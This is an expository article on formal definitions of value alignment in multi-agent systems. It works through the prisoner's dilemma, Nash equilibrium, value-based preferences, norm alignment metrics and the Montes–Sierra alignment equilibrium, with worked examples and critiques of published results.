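# Value alignment as an equilibrium: formal definitions for systems of interacting agents

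## Games, values and norms: the concepts the definitions use

Value alignment is the requirement that artificial agents, meaning programs or robots that choose their own actions, behave according to human values. Most research on it studies one agent at a time. The survey *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2025) found few studies of whole systems of agents built on language models, and argues that governance has to cover individual agents, how they interact, and the structures they work in.

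A smaller body of work starts from the system of agents and uses game theory, the mathematics of situations where each party's outcome depends on what the others do. Its best-known definition is the alignment equilibrium, a situation in which no agent can raise its alignment with a value by changing only its own strategy. Nieves Montes and Carles Sierra, at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in Barcelona, proposed it in *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems* (2021).

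An analysis of a value like equality should start with the system, because inspecting a single agent cannot settle whether the system serves that value. If an agent always cooperates and its partner does the same, the two end up equally well off. If the partner never cooperates, the partner takes everything and the agent gets nothing, even though the agent has behaved identically. More cooperation does not always mean more equality either. In the game that Montes and Sierra analyse, two agents that never cooperate are exactly as equal as two that always do.

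Some values, such as a ban on lying, concern the act itself, so an examiner can check them one agent at a time. This is not possible for values that concern who gets what.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, John Nash (1950) described a game as consisting of players, a finite list of pure strategies for each player, and a payoff to every player for every combination of strategies. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this kind at the RAND Corporation in 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Albert Tucker is usually credited with the story that gave the game its name, in which two arrested robbers are held in separate cells and each can confess or stay silent. Staying silent counts as cooperating, and confessing counts as defecting. *Value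 alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) and later work by Montes and Sierra use the following payoffs, with player A's first in each pair.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 6, 6 | 0, 9 |
| **A defects** | 9, 0 | 3, 3 |

If B cooperates, A gets 6 by cooperating and 9 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. A therefore gets 3 more by defecting in either case, and so does B, because the table is symmetric. A *best reply* is a strategy that gives a player at least as high a payoff as any other, given what the others do. Here defection is each player's best reply to either choice by the other.

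A *Nash equilibrium* is a strategy profile (a list with one strategy for each player) in which every player's strategy is a best reply to the rest. Write u_A and u_B for the two players' payoffs. The profile (a\*, b\*) is an equilibrium if

u_A(a\*, b\*) ≥ u_A(a, b\*) for every strategy a open to A, and

u_B(a\*, b\*) ≥ u_B(a\*, b) for every strategy b open to B.

Mutual defection is an equilibrium because a player who switches alone drops from 3 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not, because either player could go from 6 to 9 by defecting. In the other two cells, the cooperator could go from 0 to 3 by defecting. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, even though both players would prefer mutual cooperation. Reaching it would require them to switch together, which the theory gives them no way to arrange. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) assumes that players neither communicate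 nor form coalitions.

An outcome is *Pareto optimal* if no alternative makes one player better off without making another worse off. Mutual defection, with payoffs (3, 3), is not Pareto optimal because (6, 6) is better for both players. The other three outcomes are. Even (9, 0) qualifies, because every alternative gives A less. Pareto optimality is therefore no guide to equality, since the most unequal outcomes in this game are Pareto optimal and one of the two equal outcomes is not.

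Players may also randomise. A *mixed strategy* gives a probability to each pure strategy, and the payoff becomes an average over what might happen. If A cooperates with probability p and B with probability q, A's expected payoff is

6pq + 0·p(1 − q) + 9(1 − p)q + 3(1 − p)(1 − q) = 3 − 3p + 6q.

A controls only p, which enters A's expected payoff with a minus sign, so A does best by setting p to zero whatever B does. Randomising therefore gives A no reason to cooperate. It also cannot make both players better off than the (6, 6) they get from mutual cooperation, because their expected payoffs add up to 6 + 3(p + q), which peaks at 12 when both always cooperate. In some other prisoner's dilemmas, randomising can make both better off. To rule this out in a symmetric game, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the reward for mutual cooperation must be at least half the sum of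 the lone defector's and the lone cooperator's payoffs. This game meets the condition, since the reward is 6 and half the sum is 4.5.

Mixed strategies matter mainly because Nash used them to prove that every finite game of this kind has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise. Some games have no equilibrium without randomisation. For example, if one player wins when two coins match and the other wins when they differ, the loser always wants to switch. Nash's proof maps each strategy profile to the set of best replies to it. By Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, some profile belongs to its own set of best replies, which is the definition of an equilibrium.

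### When the game repeats

Agents in a working system usually interact more than once. In a repeated game, "cooperate" and "defect" are moves, and a strategy is a rule that specifies a move for every possible history of play. For instance, *tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

In a repeated game, what rational players do depends on whether they know when the game ends. If both know there will be exactly ten rounds, both defect in the tenth because nothing follows it. Since they will defect in the tenth round whatever happens in the ninth, they defect in the ninth too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Real people mostly ignore this reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that they play long games of fixed length much as they play games of uncertain length, except in the last few rounds.

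Suppose instead that after each round the game continues with probability δ, so no round is certain to be the last. Against a tit-for-tat player, always cooperating earns 6/(1 − δ) on average over the whole game. Always defecting earns 9 once and 3 in every later round, for an average total of 9 + 3δ/(1 − δ). Alternating between defecting and cooperating earns 9 and 0 in turn, for an average total of 9/(1 − δ²). Always cooperating does at least as well as either alternative when δ is ½ or more, and no other plan beats the best of these three against tit-for-tat. So with these payoffs, two tit-for-tat players are in a Nash equilibrium when δ is at least ½, and they cooperate in every round.

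But two players who always defect are also in equilibrium. More generally, the folk theorem of game theory shows that for any fraction of rounds, from none to all, the indefinitely repeated game has an equilibrium in which the players cooperate in that fraction, provided they give the future enough weight. Tit-for-tat has done well in practice, winning both of Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, the second against entrants who had all seen the results of the first. But repetition only makes good outcomes possible and does not select them over bad ones. Any definition of alignment as an equilibrium of a repeated game has this problem, because an equilibrium can be stable and still be poor by the standard of the value in question.

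### Values and norms

Nothing so far involves values. Payoffs record what each player gets, but a player might care about something else. To describe what that could be, the literature on value alignment in multiagent systems draws on the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. His *Basic Human Values* follows a tradition that treats values as the criteria people use to judge actions, people and events, and it identifies ten that people in all cultures recognise. *Schwartz Value Theory* arranges them around two conflicts. Power, achievement and hedonism conflict with benevolence and universalism, while self-direction and stimulation conflict with tradition, conformity and security. Equality belongs under universalism. A 2012 revision, *Refining the theory of basic individual values*, distinguishes 19 values.

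Computer scientists have adopted Schwartz's general idea of a value more than his list of values. Sierra and colleagues treat a value as a ranking of states of the world. Someone who values equality between men and women prefers a state in which both are paid equally to one in which women earn less, and will support actions that lead to the preferred state. The ranking belongs to a particular agent, so two agents may both say they value equality and still rank the same states differently. This definition is consequentialist because it describes a value entirely in terms of preferred outcomes. It is narrower than Schwartz's, which also allows values to concern ways of behaving, but it fits game theory, where the players' choices jointly produce outcomes.

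Ranking states "by fairness" still requires someone to specify what fairness means in the case at hand. *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) represents a value as a taxonomy, with an abstract label at the top, more specific notions below it, and properties that a program can check at the bottom. Its example is uHelp, an app through which people find help with everyday tasks. A community of single mothers took fairness to mean that nobody asks for more help than she offers. That definition did not suit a community that supports older people, because the older members mostly ask for help and seldom volunteer, so fairness there meant dividing the work evenly among the volunteers.

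Mistakes are easy to make when turning a value's label into a formal property. Osman and d'Inverno's formula for balanced give and take is satisfied when the ratio of requests to offers exceeds 1, so members who ask for more than they give satisfy it. This is the reverse of the definition in words and probably a slip, but a program that ran the formula as printed would report high fairness in a community of free riders.

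In this literature, a *norm* is a rule imposed on the system from outside the agents that changes which actions are possible or what they lead to. Sierra and colleagues give the example of a 20% income tax, under which receiving a salary raises an agent's money by only 80% of the salary. A ban removes an action altogether. Montes and Sierra distinguish norms from strategies because a strategy is part of an agent's own decision-making, while a norm is set by the designer and beyond the agents' control.

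The distinction matters because a norm can change a game's equilibrium without changing what the players want. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a player always gains 3 by defecting. A fine of 4 for each defection turns that gain into a loss of 1. Cooperating is then the best reply to either move, so two players who are as selfish as before end up at (6, 6).

### What "alignment" relates to what

Researchers use the word "alignment" for at least three different relations, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

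One form of value alignment is a relation between an agent and a human value. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines value alignment as the requirement that the decisions and behaviour of AI systems obey ethical principles and human values. For example, a navigation app might add two minutes to a route to avoid the street past a school at closing time, because its user cares about children's safety. Osman and d'Inverno score this relation by multiplying the degree to which behaviour satisfies each checkable property by that property's importance, then averaging the results. Behaviour that satisfies one property to degree 0.5, with importance 1, and another to degree 0.9, with importance 0.5, scores (0.5 + 0.45)/2 = 0.475. The "entity" they score may be a single agent, but in this numerical example it is a whole community.

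A norm can also be aligned with a value. A speed limit on the street past the school serves children's safety even if drivers obey it only to avoid fines. *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2022) searches for such norms automatically. *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) uses "equilibrium" for a society whose norms agree with its members' values, which is different from a Nash equilibrium.

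Finally, agents can be aligned with each other, meaning that they want similar things. The two players in the prisoner's dilemma are only partly aligned, because both prefer (6, 6) to (3, 3) but they rank (9, 0) and (0, 9) in opposite orders. If each player cared only about the sum of the two payoffs, the dilemma would disappear. The sum is 12 when both cooperate, 9 when only one does and 6 when neither does, so cooperating always adds 3 to it. Whether this alignment is good for people outside the game depends on what the moves represent. For two petrol stations on the same road, cooperating could mean keeping prices high, and defecting could mean undercutting the neighbour. If the owners cared only about their joint profit, they would be perfectly aligned with each other, but their customers would pay more for petrol.

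## Measuring how well a norm serves a value

A speed limit past a school may serve children's safety better than a warning sign does, but showing this requires comparing what happens under each. Sierra and colleagues quantified that comparison in a model they presented at a workshop in 2019. Montes and Sierra (2020) built their equilibrium concepts on this model, so much of what follows also applies to the alignment equilibrium.

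### From states to a degree of alignment

The model consists of states of the world and transitions between them. An action moves the world from one state, s, to another, s′, and a path is a sequence of transitions. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a state can be the pair (x, y), where x and y are the wealth players A and B have each accumulated so far.

A *value-based preference*, written Prf(s, s′), is a number from −1 to 1 that expresses how much better or worse state s′ is than state s for a given agent with respect to a given value. It should depend only on features of the states that are relevant to that value. For equality between men and women, for example, it should depend on whether their salaries are equal, not on how much engineers are paid in general. Sierra and colleagues did not specify how to calculate the number from these features. In 2024, Osman and d'Inverno found that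 nobody had yet proposed a foundational computational model of values, and they offered their taxonomies as one.

Norms, such as an income tax, enter the model by changing where actions lead. The *degree of alignment* of a norm n with a value v is the average preference over all transitions on all the paths that are possible under the norm:

Algn(n, v) = (sum of Prf(s, s′) over every transition of every path) ÷ (total number of transitions on those paths).

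A positive result means that the norm is aligned with the value, and a negative one that it is misaligned.

This average gives every transition the same weight, so long paths count for more than short ones. If one path has a single transition with preference −1 and another has three transitions with preference 0, the degree of alignment is −1/4. Barez and Torr (2023), in *Measuring Value Alignment*, restated the model but averaged within each path and then across paths, which gives −1/2. The two versions agree when all paths are equally long. The difference matters if disasters end paths early, because Barez and Torr's version gives a disaster more weight the sooner it ends the path.

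A norm's degree of alignment also counts changes that would have happened without the norm. If cars are getting better brakes, roads may become safer every year under any speed limit, so even a bad limit will score above zero. *Relative alignment*, the difference Algn(n₁, v) − Algn(n₂, v), avoids this problem when n₂ stands for having no norm.

Most worlds have too many paths to list. Sierra and colleagues therefore sample paths of a fixed length at random and average over those.

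### Three taxes and four ideas of equality

They tried the model on the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 6, 9, 3 and 0, played for 10 rounds, and sampled 20,000 paths. They compared playing without tax to playing under two taxes on each round's gains. The incremental tax takes nothing from a gain of 3, but takes 3 from a gain of 6 and 5 from a gain of 9. The flat tax takes a third of every gain. After tax, A and B receive:

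| | No tax | Incremental tax | Flat tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6, 6 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| A defects, B cooperates | 9, 0 | 4, 0 | 6, 0 |
| A cooperates, B defects | 0, 9 | 0, 4 | 0, 6 |
| Both defect | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |

Neither player gets any of the tax money back. The incremental tax narrows the payoff gap between a lone defector and a lone cooperator from 9 to 4. It also removes the gain from mutual cooperation, since each player gets 3 whether they both cooperate or both defect.

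Sierra and colleagues then wrote four formulas for what A might mean by "equality". Define the relative gap between the players as

gap = |x − y| / max(x, y),

which is 0 when they are equally rich and 1 when one of them has everything. Gap′ is the same quantity after the transition. Wealth never falls in this game, so the formulas simplify to:

| Name | What A is supposed to prefer | Prf(s, s′) |
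|---|---|---|
| Pure equality | More equality | gap − gap′ |
| Equality with gain | More equality, if A's own gain is not lower | (1 − gap′) · (x′ − x)/x′ |
| Gain with equality | More gain for A, if equality is not lower | (x′ − x)/(2x′) − (y′ − y)/(2y′) |
| Pure gain | More gain for A, whatever happens to equality | (x′ − x)/x′ |

Suppose both players start with nothing and cooperate in the first round. Pure equality is undefined for this round, because the gap at (0, 0) is 0/0. The natural fix is to count two players with nothing as perfectly equal.

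In the second round, A defects and B cooperates. Wealth goes from (6, 6) to (15, 6) without tax, from (3, 3) to (7, 3) under the incremental tax, and from (4, 4) to (10, 4) under the flat tax. For pure equality, the preference is 0 − 9/15 = −0.6 without tax, 0 − 4/7 ≈ −0.57 under the incremental tax and 0 − 6/10 = −0.6 under the flat tax. The other formulas give:

| | No tax | Incremental tax | Flat tax |
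|---|---|---|---|
| Equality with gain | 0.24 | 0.245 | 0.24 |
| Gain with equality | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Pure gain | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

Under "gain with equality", A is supposed to want more only if equality does not decrease, yet the preference is positive when the players go from perfectly equal to A having two and a half times as much as B. The formula favours any move in which A's wealth grows proportionally faster than B's. "Equality with gain" and "pure gain" cannot be negative in this game, so no norm can count as misaligned under them.

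In the experiment, each player either always made the same move or chose at random. Sierra and colleagues reported only how the norms ranked:

| | A always cooperates, B random | A always defects, B random | A random, B always cooperates | A random, B always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure equality | Incremental best, others tie | Incremental best, others tie | Incremental best, others tie | Incremental best, others tie |
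| Equality with gain | All tie | All tie | All tie | Incremental best, others tie |
| Gain with equality | All tie | All tie | All tie | Incremental best, others tie |
| Pure gain | No tax, then flat, then incremental | No tax and incremental tie, flat last | All tie | No tax and incremental tie, flat last |

When both players chose at random, they reported a tie between all three norms under every formula.

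We can easily confirm by hand that the incremental tax succeeds under pure equality. Along a path, the gap after one round is the gap before the next, so the intermediate terms cancel and only the first and last gaps remain. If the players start equal, the degree of alignment is minus the average final gap, divided by 10. Suppose A always defects and B defects in five of the ten rounds. Without tax, A ends with 60 and B with 15, a gap of 0.75, so the path contributes −0.075. Under the incremental tax, they end with 35 and 15, a gap of about 0.57, so the path contributes about −0.057.

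So the incremental tax ranks first only because it is the least misaligned of the three. If the players start out equal, no norm can score above zero on pure equality. A tax that left each player with one unit of wealth would score higher than all three, since the formula doesn't depend on how much the players have.

### Results that do not fit together

The flat tax ties with no tax under pure equality because it takes the same share of every gain. If the players start with nothing, each one's wealth is always two-thirds of what it would have been without the tax, so the ratio between them stays the same. The other three formulas also consist entirely of ratios. Pure gain, for example, is (x′ − x)/x′, which stays the same when x and x′ both shrink by a third. The flat tax and no tax should therefore tie in every case, yet under pure gain Sierra and colleagues rank them differently in three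 of the four cases above.

Starting wealth could explain this, because the tax applies to gains, not existing wealth. If A starts with 6 and both players cooperate, pure gain gives 6/12 = 0.5 without tax and 4/10 = 0.4 under the flat tax. Sierra and colleagues do not say what the players start with. But if A starts with anything, having no tax should also score higher when B always cooperates, and they report a tie there. That tie is unlikely to come from treating small differences as equal, because the incremental tax also ties with no tax when B always cooperates, even though it takes at least half of everything A wins.

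"Gain with equality" has a similar problem. Swapping the two players reverses the sign of the formula, so if they start equally rich, the results for "A always defects, B random" must be the negatives of those for "A random, B always defects". A three-way tie in one case therefore implies one in the other, but the reported results have a tie in the first and the incremental tax ahead in the second.

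The reported tie when both players choose at random is also doubtful for pure equality. Sierra and colleagues explain it by saying that random play leads to an egalitarian society. The players do have equal wealth on average, but in a single game one usually gets ahead. If both start with nothing, the final gap averages about 0.28 without tax and 0.23 under the incremental tax. That difference is bigger than the one when A always cooperates and B plays at random (0.59 against 0.56), where they rank the incremental tax first.

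Sampling error may cause some of this, and it would be easy to remove. When one player's moves are fixed, ten rounds allow only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths, far fewer than the 20,000 sampled, so a program could compute the exact average. Until someone does, the ranking under pure equality with one player fixed is the part of the experiment to rely on.

### What the average leaves out

Since only outcomes count in this model, a lie and the truth get the same score if they lead to the same state. A designer can work around this by making "someone has lied" a feature of the state, but has to anticipate which acts will matter.

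The formula also treats all transitions as equally likely, which Sierra and colleagues admit is unrealistic. In Barez and Torr's example of a self-driving car, each transition has a probability, such as 0.6 for an accident when the car drives fast in an unsafe state. They score the norm "always drive slowly" at 0 for safety and "drive fast when safe" at about −0.22. But their formula weights all paths equally and doesn't use the probabilities, so a one-in-a-million accident would count as much as a likely one. Weighting each path by its probability would fix this wherever the probabilities are known. Sierra and colleagues suggest this as an extension, along with giving more weight to the distant future.

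The most serious simplification is that the players act at random, because it removes the main way norms work. Sierra and colleagues assume that norms influence behaviour through incentives, but in their experiment a player who chooses at random defects half the time however heavy the tax on defecting. A tax large enough to make two selfish players cooperate would appear in the results only as lost money.

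Letting the players respond would also change how the three taxes compare. Defecting earns more than cooperating under each of them: 3 more with no tax, 2 more with the flat tax, and 1 or 3 more with the incremental tax, depending on what the other player does. Two selfish players who start equal would therefore defect throughout and stay equal under all three norms, so the incremental tax would lose its advantage. The alignment equilibrium, the subject of the next section, replaces random moves with strategies the players choose.

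### Several people, several values

Everything so far concerns one agent and one value. A group with several values has to combine its members' preferences, and the order in which it combines them can change the result.

Say a town moves a bus stop, and two residents, Ann and Ben, judge the change by mobility and by quiet. The new stop is closer to Ann's home but noisier for her, so her preferences for the change are 0.8 on mobility and −0.4 on quiet. Ben's are −0.4 on mobility and 0.8 on quiet. Ann cares only about quiet, and Ben cares only about mobility.

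If each resident first combines their own two values, both get −0.4, and so does the group. If the town instead averages each value across residents first, it gets 0.2 for mobility and 0.2 for quiet, so the overall result is 0.2 however it weights the two. The move is therefore misaligned by the first calculation but aligned by the second, which loses the information that each resident cares most about what they are losing.

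As Sierra and colleagues point out, plain averages at both steps give the same result in either order. Here that result is 0.2, provided Ann and Ben weight the two values equally. Even with equal weights, the order matters if the group's score is that of its least satisfied member. Combining values first gives 0.2, because Ann and Ben each average 0.2. Combining people first gives −0.4 for each value, and so −0.4 overall.

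*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) points out that the choice of method is itself a value judgement, since different methods are likely to favour different stakeholders and can lead to different versions of alignment. An earlier method by Roger Lera-Leri and colleagues makes the choice explicit with a parameter that runs from utilitarian to egalitarian. At the utilitarian end, the method minimises the total distance between the group's position and its members' positions. At the egalitarian end, it minimises the largest distance. If three people give privacy weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the utilitarian rule gives the group a weight of 0.2 and the egalitarian rule gives 0.5.

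### Learning what people value

Sierra and colleagues took the preferences as given. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a way to learn them from data in two steps. An algorithm first learns what each value means from experts' comparisons of pairs of behaviours, then infers from an agent's choices how much weight the agent gives each value.

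Weights can be hard to infer from behaviour. In the article's example, a driver can take a city route that scores −1.8 for time and −2.0 for fuel, or a highway that scores −2.1 for time and −1.2 for fuel. A driver who cares twice as much about time as about fuel gets 2(−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 for the city and 2(−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4 for the highway, and so takes the highway, even though it is slower. An observer could easily conclude that this driver cares more about fuel.

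In a simulation of firefighters who weigh professional practice against saving lives at all costs, the method recovered the agents' weights to within about 0.002. In another, on part of Shanghai's road network, it reproduced the simulated drivers' routes perfectly but got some of their weights wrong, because fast roads also tend to save fuel and so several combinations of weights lead to the same routes. A system with the wrong weights could start choosing badly if fast roads no longer tended to save fuel, for example if the driver switched to an electric car.

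*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to groups. Agents compare pairs of behaviours, once for each value and once overall. From these comparisons, the algorithm learns one shared meaning for each value and a small number of clusters of agents who weight the values similarly. It then trains a policy for each cluster and collects the agents' feedback on the resulting behaviour.

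They tested it on simulated agents whose values they knew. With 15 firefighters who held five different value systems, the clusters correctly predicted about 97% of the agents' overall comparisons, while an existing algorithm predicted 92%. In eight of ten runs, the algorithm found four clusters instead of five. In a driving simulation with 14 value systems, it found between four and six clusters and predicted about 91% of the comparisons. Some minority views are evidently merged into larger groups, which reduces average accuracy only slightly.

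Both studies assume that people roughly agree on what each value means and differ only in how much it matters to them. That assumption would not hold for the two uHelp communities described by Osman and d'Inverno, which understood fairness in incompatible ways.

*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Each agent has its own judgement of how well every option serves every value, its own weights, and a limit on how far it will compromise. Agents repeatedly adjust their positions towards those of others within that limit and break off contact with anyone who ends up outside it. Each group that remains reaches its own agreement.

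Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues applied the method to 876 participants in a consultation on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. The data did not include people's willingness to compromise, so the researchers set the limits themselves, based on how far apart the participants were. The widest limit produced a single group, a middle one produced eight, and the narrowest produced 45, many with only one member. With eight groups, becoming the sustainable energy provider for the whole country was one group's favourite option and another's least favourite.

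Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues report that participants were better off under their group's agreement than under Lera-Leri's single consensus. Part of this improvement follows from the measure, which is how close each person's position is to their group's agreement. Someone in a group of one would therefore get a perfect score. Separate agreements are useful where the municipality can make separate decisions, and Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest it could adopt different policies in different areas. If it can adopt only one policy, it still has to choose among the eight agreements.

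## The alignment equilibrium and its relation to Nash equilibrium

In Sierra and colleagues' tax experiment, the players moved at random. Montes and Sierra use the same degree of alignment, which averages value-based preferences over the transitions that occur, but apply it to agents that choose their strategies. They ask which combinations of strategies would last if each agent tried to maximize its alignment with some value.

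### The two definitions

Suppose n agents interact under a fixed set of norms. Agent i follows a strategy eᵢ, and e = (e₁, …, eₙ) is the strategy profile. Let Algnᵢ(e) be agent i's degree of alignment, with respect to the value chosen for i, when the agents play e. The profile e\* is an *alignment equilibrium* if, for every agent i,

Algnᵢ(e\*) ≥ Algnᵢ(eᵢ, e\*₋ᵢ) for every strategy eᵢ open to i,

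where e\*₋ᵢ stands for the equilibrium strategies of everyone except i. In words, no agent can raise its own degree of alignment by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs.

The profile e\* has *Pareto optimal alignment* if there is no other profile e with

Algnᵢ(e) ≥ Algnᵢ(e\*) for every agent i, and

Algnⱼ(e) > Algnⱼ(e\*) for at least one agent j.

That is, no change of strategies, even a joint one, would raise one agent's alignment without lowering another's.

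Each agent has its own alignment function, so the definitions can assess different agents by different values. This suits systems whose agents act for different people. Take one round of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 6, 9, 3 and 0, and assess A by personal gain and B by equality. For personal gain, Montes and Sierra score rewards of 0, 3, 6 and 9 as −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1. For equality, they score the state that a transition leads to as

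1 − 2|x − y| / (x + y),

where x and y are the players' wealth. If both start with nothing, one round scores 1 when they make the same move and −1 when only one defects. The degrees of alignment, with A's first, are:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 1/3, 1 | −1, −1 |
| **A defects** | 1, −1 | −1/3, 1 |

Whatever B does, A does better by defecting, and B does best by matching A, so mutual defection is the only alignment equilibrium. Its alignment is not Pareto optimal, because mutual cooperation would raise A's alignment from −1/3 to 1/3 and leave B's at 1. The profile in which A alone defects has Pareto optimal alignment, since every alternative is worse for A, but it gives B the lowest possible score for equality.

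### Why whole strategies instead of single moves

Textbooks often introduce Nash equilibrium for a single round, with one action per player. Montes and Sierra argue that this version does not fit their problem because agents usually interact repeatedly and because alignment with a value matters, not the reward from a round.

How a move affects equality depends on the moves before it. Suppose A defects and B cooperates in the first round, which takes their wealth to (9, 0) and scores −1. If both cooperate in the second round, they reach (15, 6), which scores about 0.14. If A cooperates and B defects instead, they reach (9, 9), which scores 1. A lone defection is therefore the worst outcome for equality in the first round, but the best in the second if B is the one who defects. So it makes little sense to ask how well a single move aligns with equality. A strategy chooses each move based on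 past play, so it can include a rule such as "let the poorer player catch up".

The original formula gives unlikely paths the same weight as likely ones, which matters when strategies involve chance. In their experiments, Montes and Sierra avoid this equal weighting by simulating many games, in which likely paths come up more often. They therefore estimate an expected value. For games of a fixed length, this is the expected sum of an agent's preferences divided by the number of rounds, which Algnᵢ denotes from here on.

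### The same condition with different payoffs

The "alignment game" has the same agents and strategies as the original game, but agent i's payoff is Algnᵢ(e). Replacing uᵢ with Algnᵢ in Nash's condition gives the definition of an alignment equilibrium, so every alignment equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the alignment game.

Conversely, as Montes and Sierra point out, the alignment equilibrium becomes an ordinary Nash equilibrium if the agents play one round and their rewards serve as preferences. The formula (2r − 9)/9 rescales rewards of up to 9 to fit between −1 and 1 and produces exactly the scores for personal gain given above. Multiplying payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant never changes which strategy is best, even when players randomise.

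The game can also have more than one round. If the number of rounds is fixed, an agent's average score for gain rises exactly when its total reward does, so the alignment equilibria for personal gain are the Nash equilibria of the whole repeated game.

Montes and Sierra write that their concept "generalises the classical Nash equilibrium" to situations that recur. This claim is true if the classical concept means single actions in a single round, judged by rewards, which is how they introduce it. But Nash's definition allows any payoffs and any strategies, so a rule for playing ten rounds counts as one strategy. Game theorists analyse tit-for-tat this way. Each concept contains the other as a special case, so neither is more general. Montes and Sierra add a particular kind of payoff, built from an explicit value and the states the agents pass through.

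Psychologists had already replaced material payoffs with other motives. *Mutual support in games* (Colman, Körner and colleagues, 2011) describes a tradition in which a player may care about its own payoff, the other player's, the sum of the two or the difference between them. An equality-seeking player maximises −|uᵢ − uⱼ|. In one round of the prisoner's dilemma, this value is 0 if the players make the same move and −9 otherwise, so the best replies are the same as under Montes and Sierra's formula for equality, which differs in tracking wealth over time.

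In their survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) model alignment among several parties as a Nash equilibrium in which each party has a utility Uᵢ, without specifying where that utility must come from. Setting Uᵢ = Algnᵢ gives the alignment equilibrium. They contrast the Nash equilibrium model with maximising a single aggregate of everyone's utilities, such as social welfare. An aggregate is a natural target for a designer who controls all the strategies. In the table above, the sum of the two alignments is highest under mutual cooperation, at 4/3, but is only 2/3 at the equilibrium of independent agents.

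### When an alignment equilibrium exists

Montes and Sierra left open the conditions under which an alignment equilibrium exists. Since the equilibrium they are looking for is a Nash equilibrium, standard theorems answer most of the question.

If agents may randomise over their strategies, at least one alignment equilibrium exists in any game with finitely many agents, finitely many actions and a fixed number of rounds, whatever the agents' values. This follows from Nash's theorem, because each agent has a finite number of pure strategies. That number can be far too large for any computer to list them all. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, an agent can face 1 + 4 + 4² + … + 4⁹ = 349,525 different histories, and a pure strategy picks one of two moves for each, so the agent has 2 to the power of 349,525 pure strategies.

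Some agents choose a value from a continuous range, such as a price or a probability of cooperating. In 1952, Irving Glicksberg extended Nash's theorem to these cases, proving that a mixed equilibrium exists if every agent's strategy set is compact and the payoffs change continuously with the strategies. A range of numbers is compact if it is bounded and includes its end points.

Agents that cooperate with a fixed probability in every round meet both conditions of Glicksberg's theorem, because their probabilities lie between 0 and 1 inclusive and their expected alignment is a polynomial in those probabilities, and therefore continuous. A mixed strategy here means that an agent draws its probability once, before the first round, and keeps it. Continuity can fail when a value has a threshold. For example, if the preference drops to −1 as soon as anyone falls below a poverty line, a tiny change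 in price can make alignment jump. The theorem then doesn't guarantee an equilibrium, although one may still exist.

Neither theorem promises an equilibrium without randomisation. Colman and colleagues discuss a game by Allan Gibbard in which two people who live together each paint their bedroom white or yellow. Player 1 is a nonconformist who wants the rooms to differ, player 2 is a conformist who wants them to match, and each has a weaker preference for white. In Schwartz's terms, self-direction motivates one and conformity the other. With their rankings spaced evenly from −1 to 1, the game is:

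| | 2 paints white | 2 paints yellow |
|---|---|---|
| **1 paints white** | −1/3, 1 | 1, −1 |
| **1 paints yellow** | 1/3, −1/3 | −1, 1/3 |

In every cell, one player wants to repaint. In the only equilibrium, which is mixed, player 1 chooses white with probability 1/4 and player 2 with probability 3/4, giving each an expected alignment of 0. The original formula ignores probabilities, so it would treat any randomising as an even coin toss. The game has no equilibrium under that formula, so the existence result depends on weighting paths by their probability.

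A pure-strategy equilibrium exists if all the agents share one alignment function and have finitely many strategies. Any profile that maximises the shared function is an equilibrium, because no agent can raise a score that is already at its maximum. For the same reason, its alignment is Pareto optimal. *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (Istrate, 2020) uses a similar argument for agents that choose whatever would be best if everyone chose it. In their simulations, Montes and Sierra found that the equilibria for equality included Pareto optimal ones. They call this interesting, but it was guaranteed because their formula gives both agents the same score for equality.

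They also suggest extending the definition to groups of agents. If this means that no group can gain by changing strategies together, an equilibrium is no longer guaranteed to exist. For example, suppose both players in a one-round prisoner's dilemma are assessed by personal gain. The pair would gain by leaving mutual defection together, and a single player would gain by leaving any of the other three outcomes, so no outcome is stable against both kinds of change.

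### Stable, but how well aligned?

An equilibrium can have low alignment. When both players value personal gain, each scores −1/3 in equilibrium, although mutual cooperation would give each 1/3. Sharing a better value does not remove the problem. If both players value equality and cooperate with probabilities p and q in a single round, their expected alignment is (2p − 1)(2q − 1). When each cooperates half the time, this is 0, and neither can raise it alone because the other's factor is 0, even though a score of 1 is possible. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* argues more generally that agents with shared, aligned values can still fail to produce an aligned system for game-theoretic reasons.

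The best reply is that it is useful to know which outcomes are stable, even when they score poorly. A perfectly equal outcome is of little use to a designer if one of the agents will abandon it in the next round. Because the degree of alignment is a number, a designer can also report each equilibrium's score next to the best attainable score. The name is still misleading, though, because people could easily take it to mean that any alignment equilibrium is a success.

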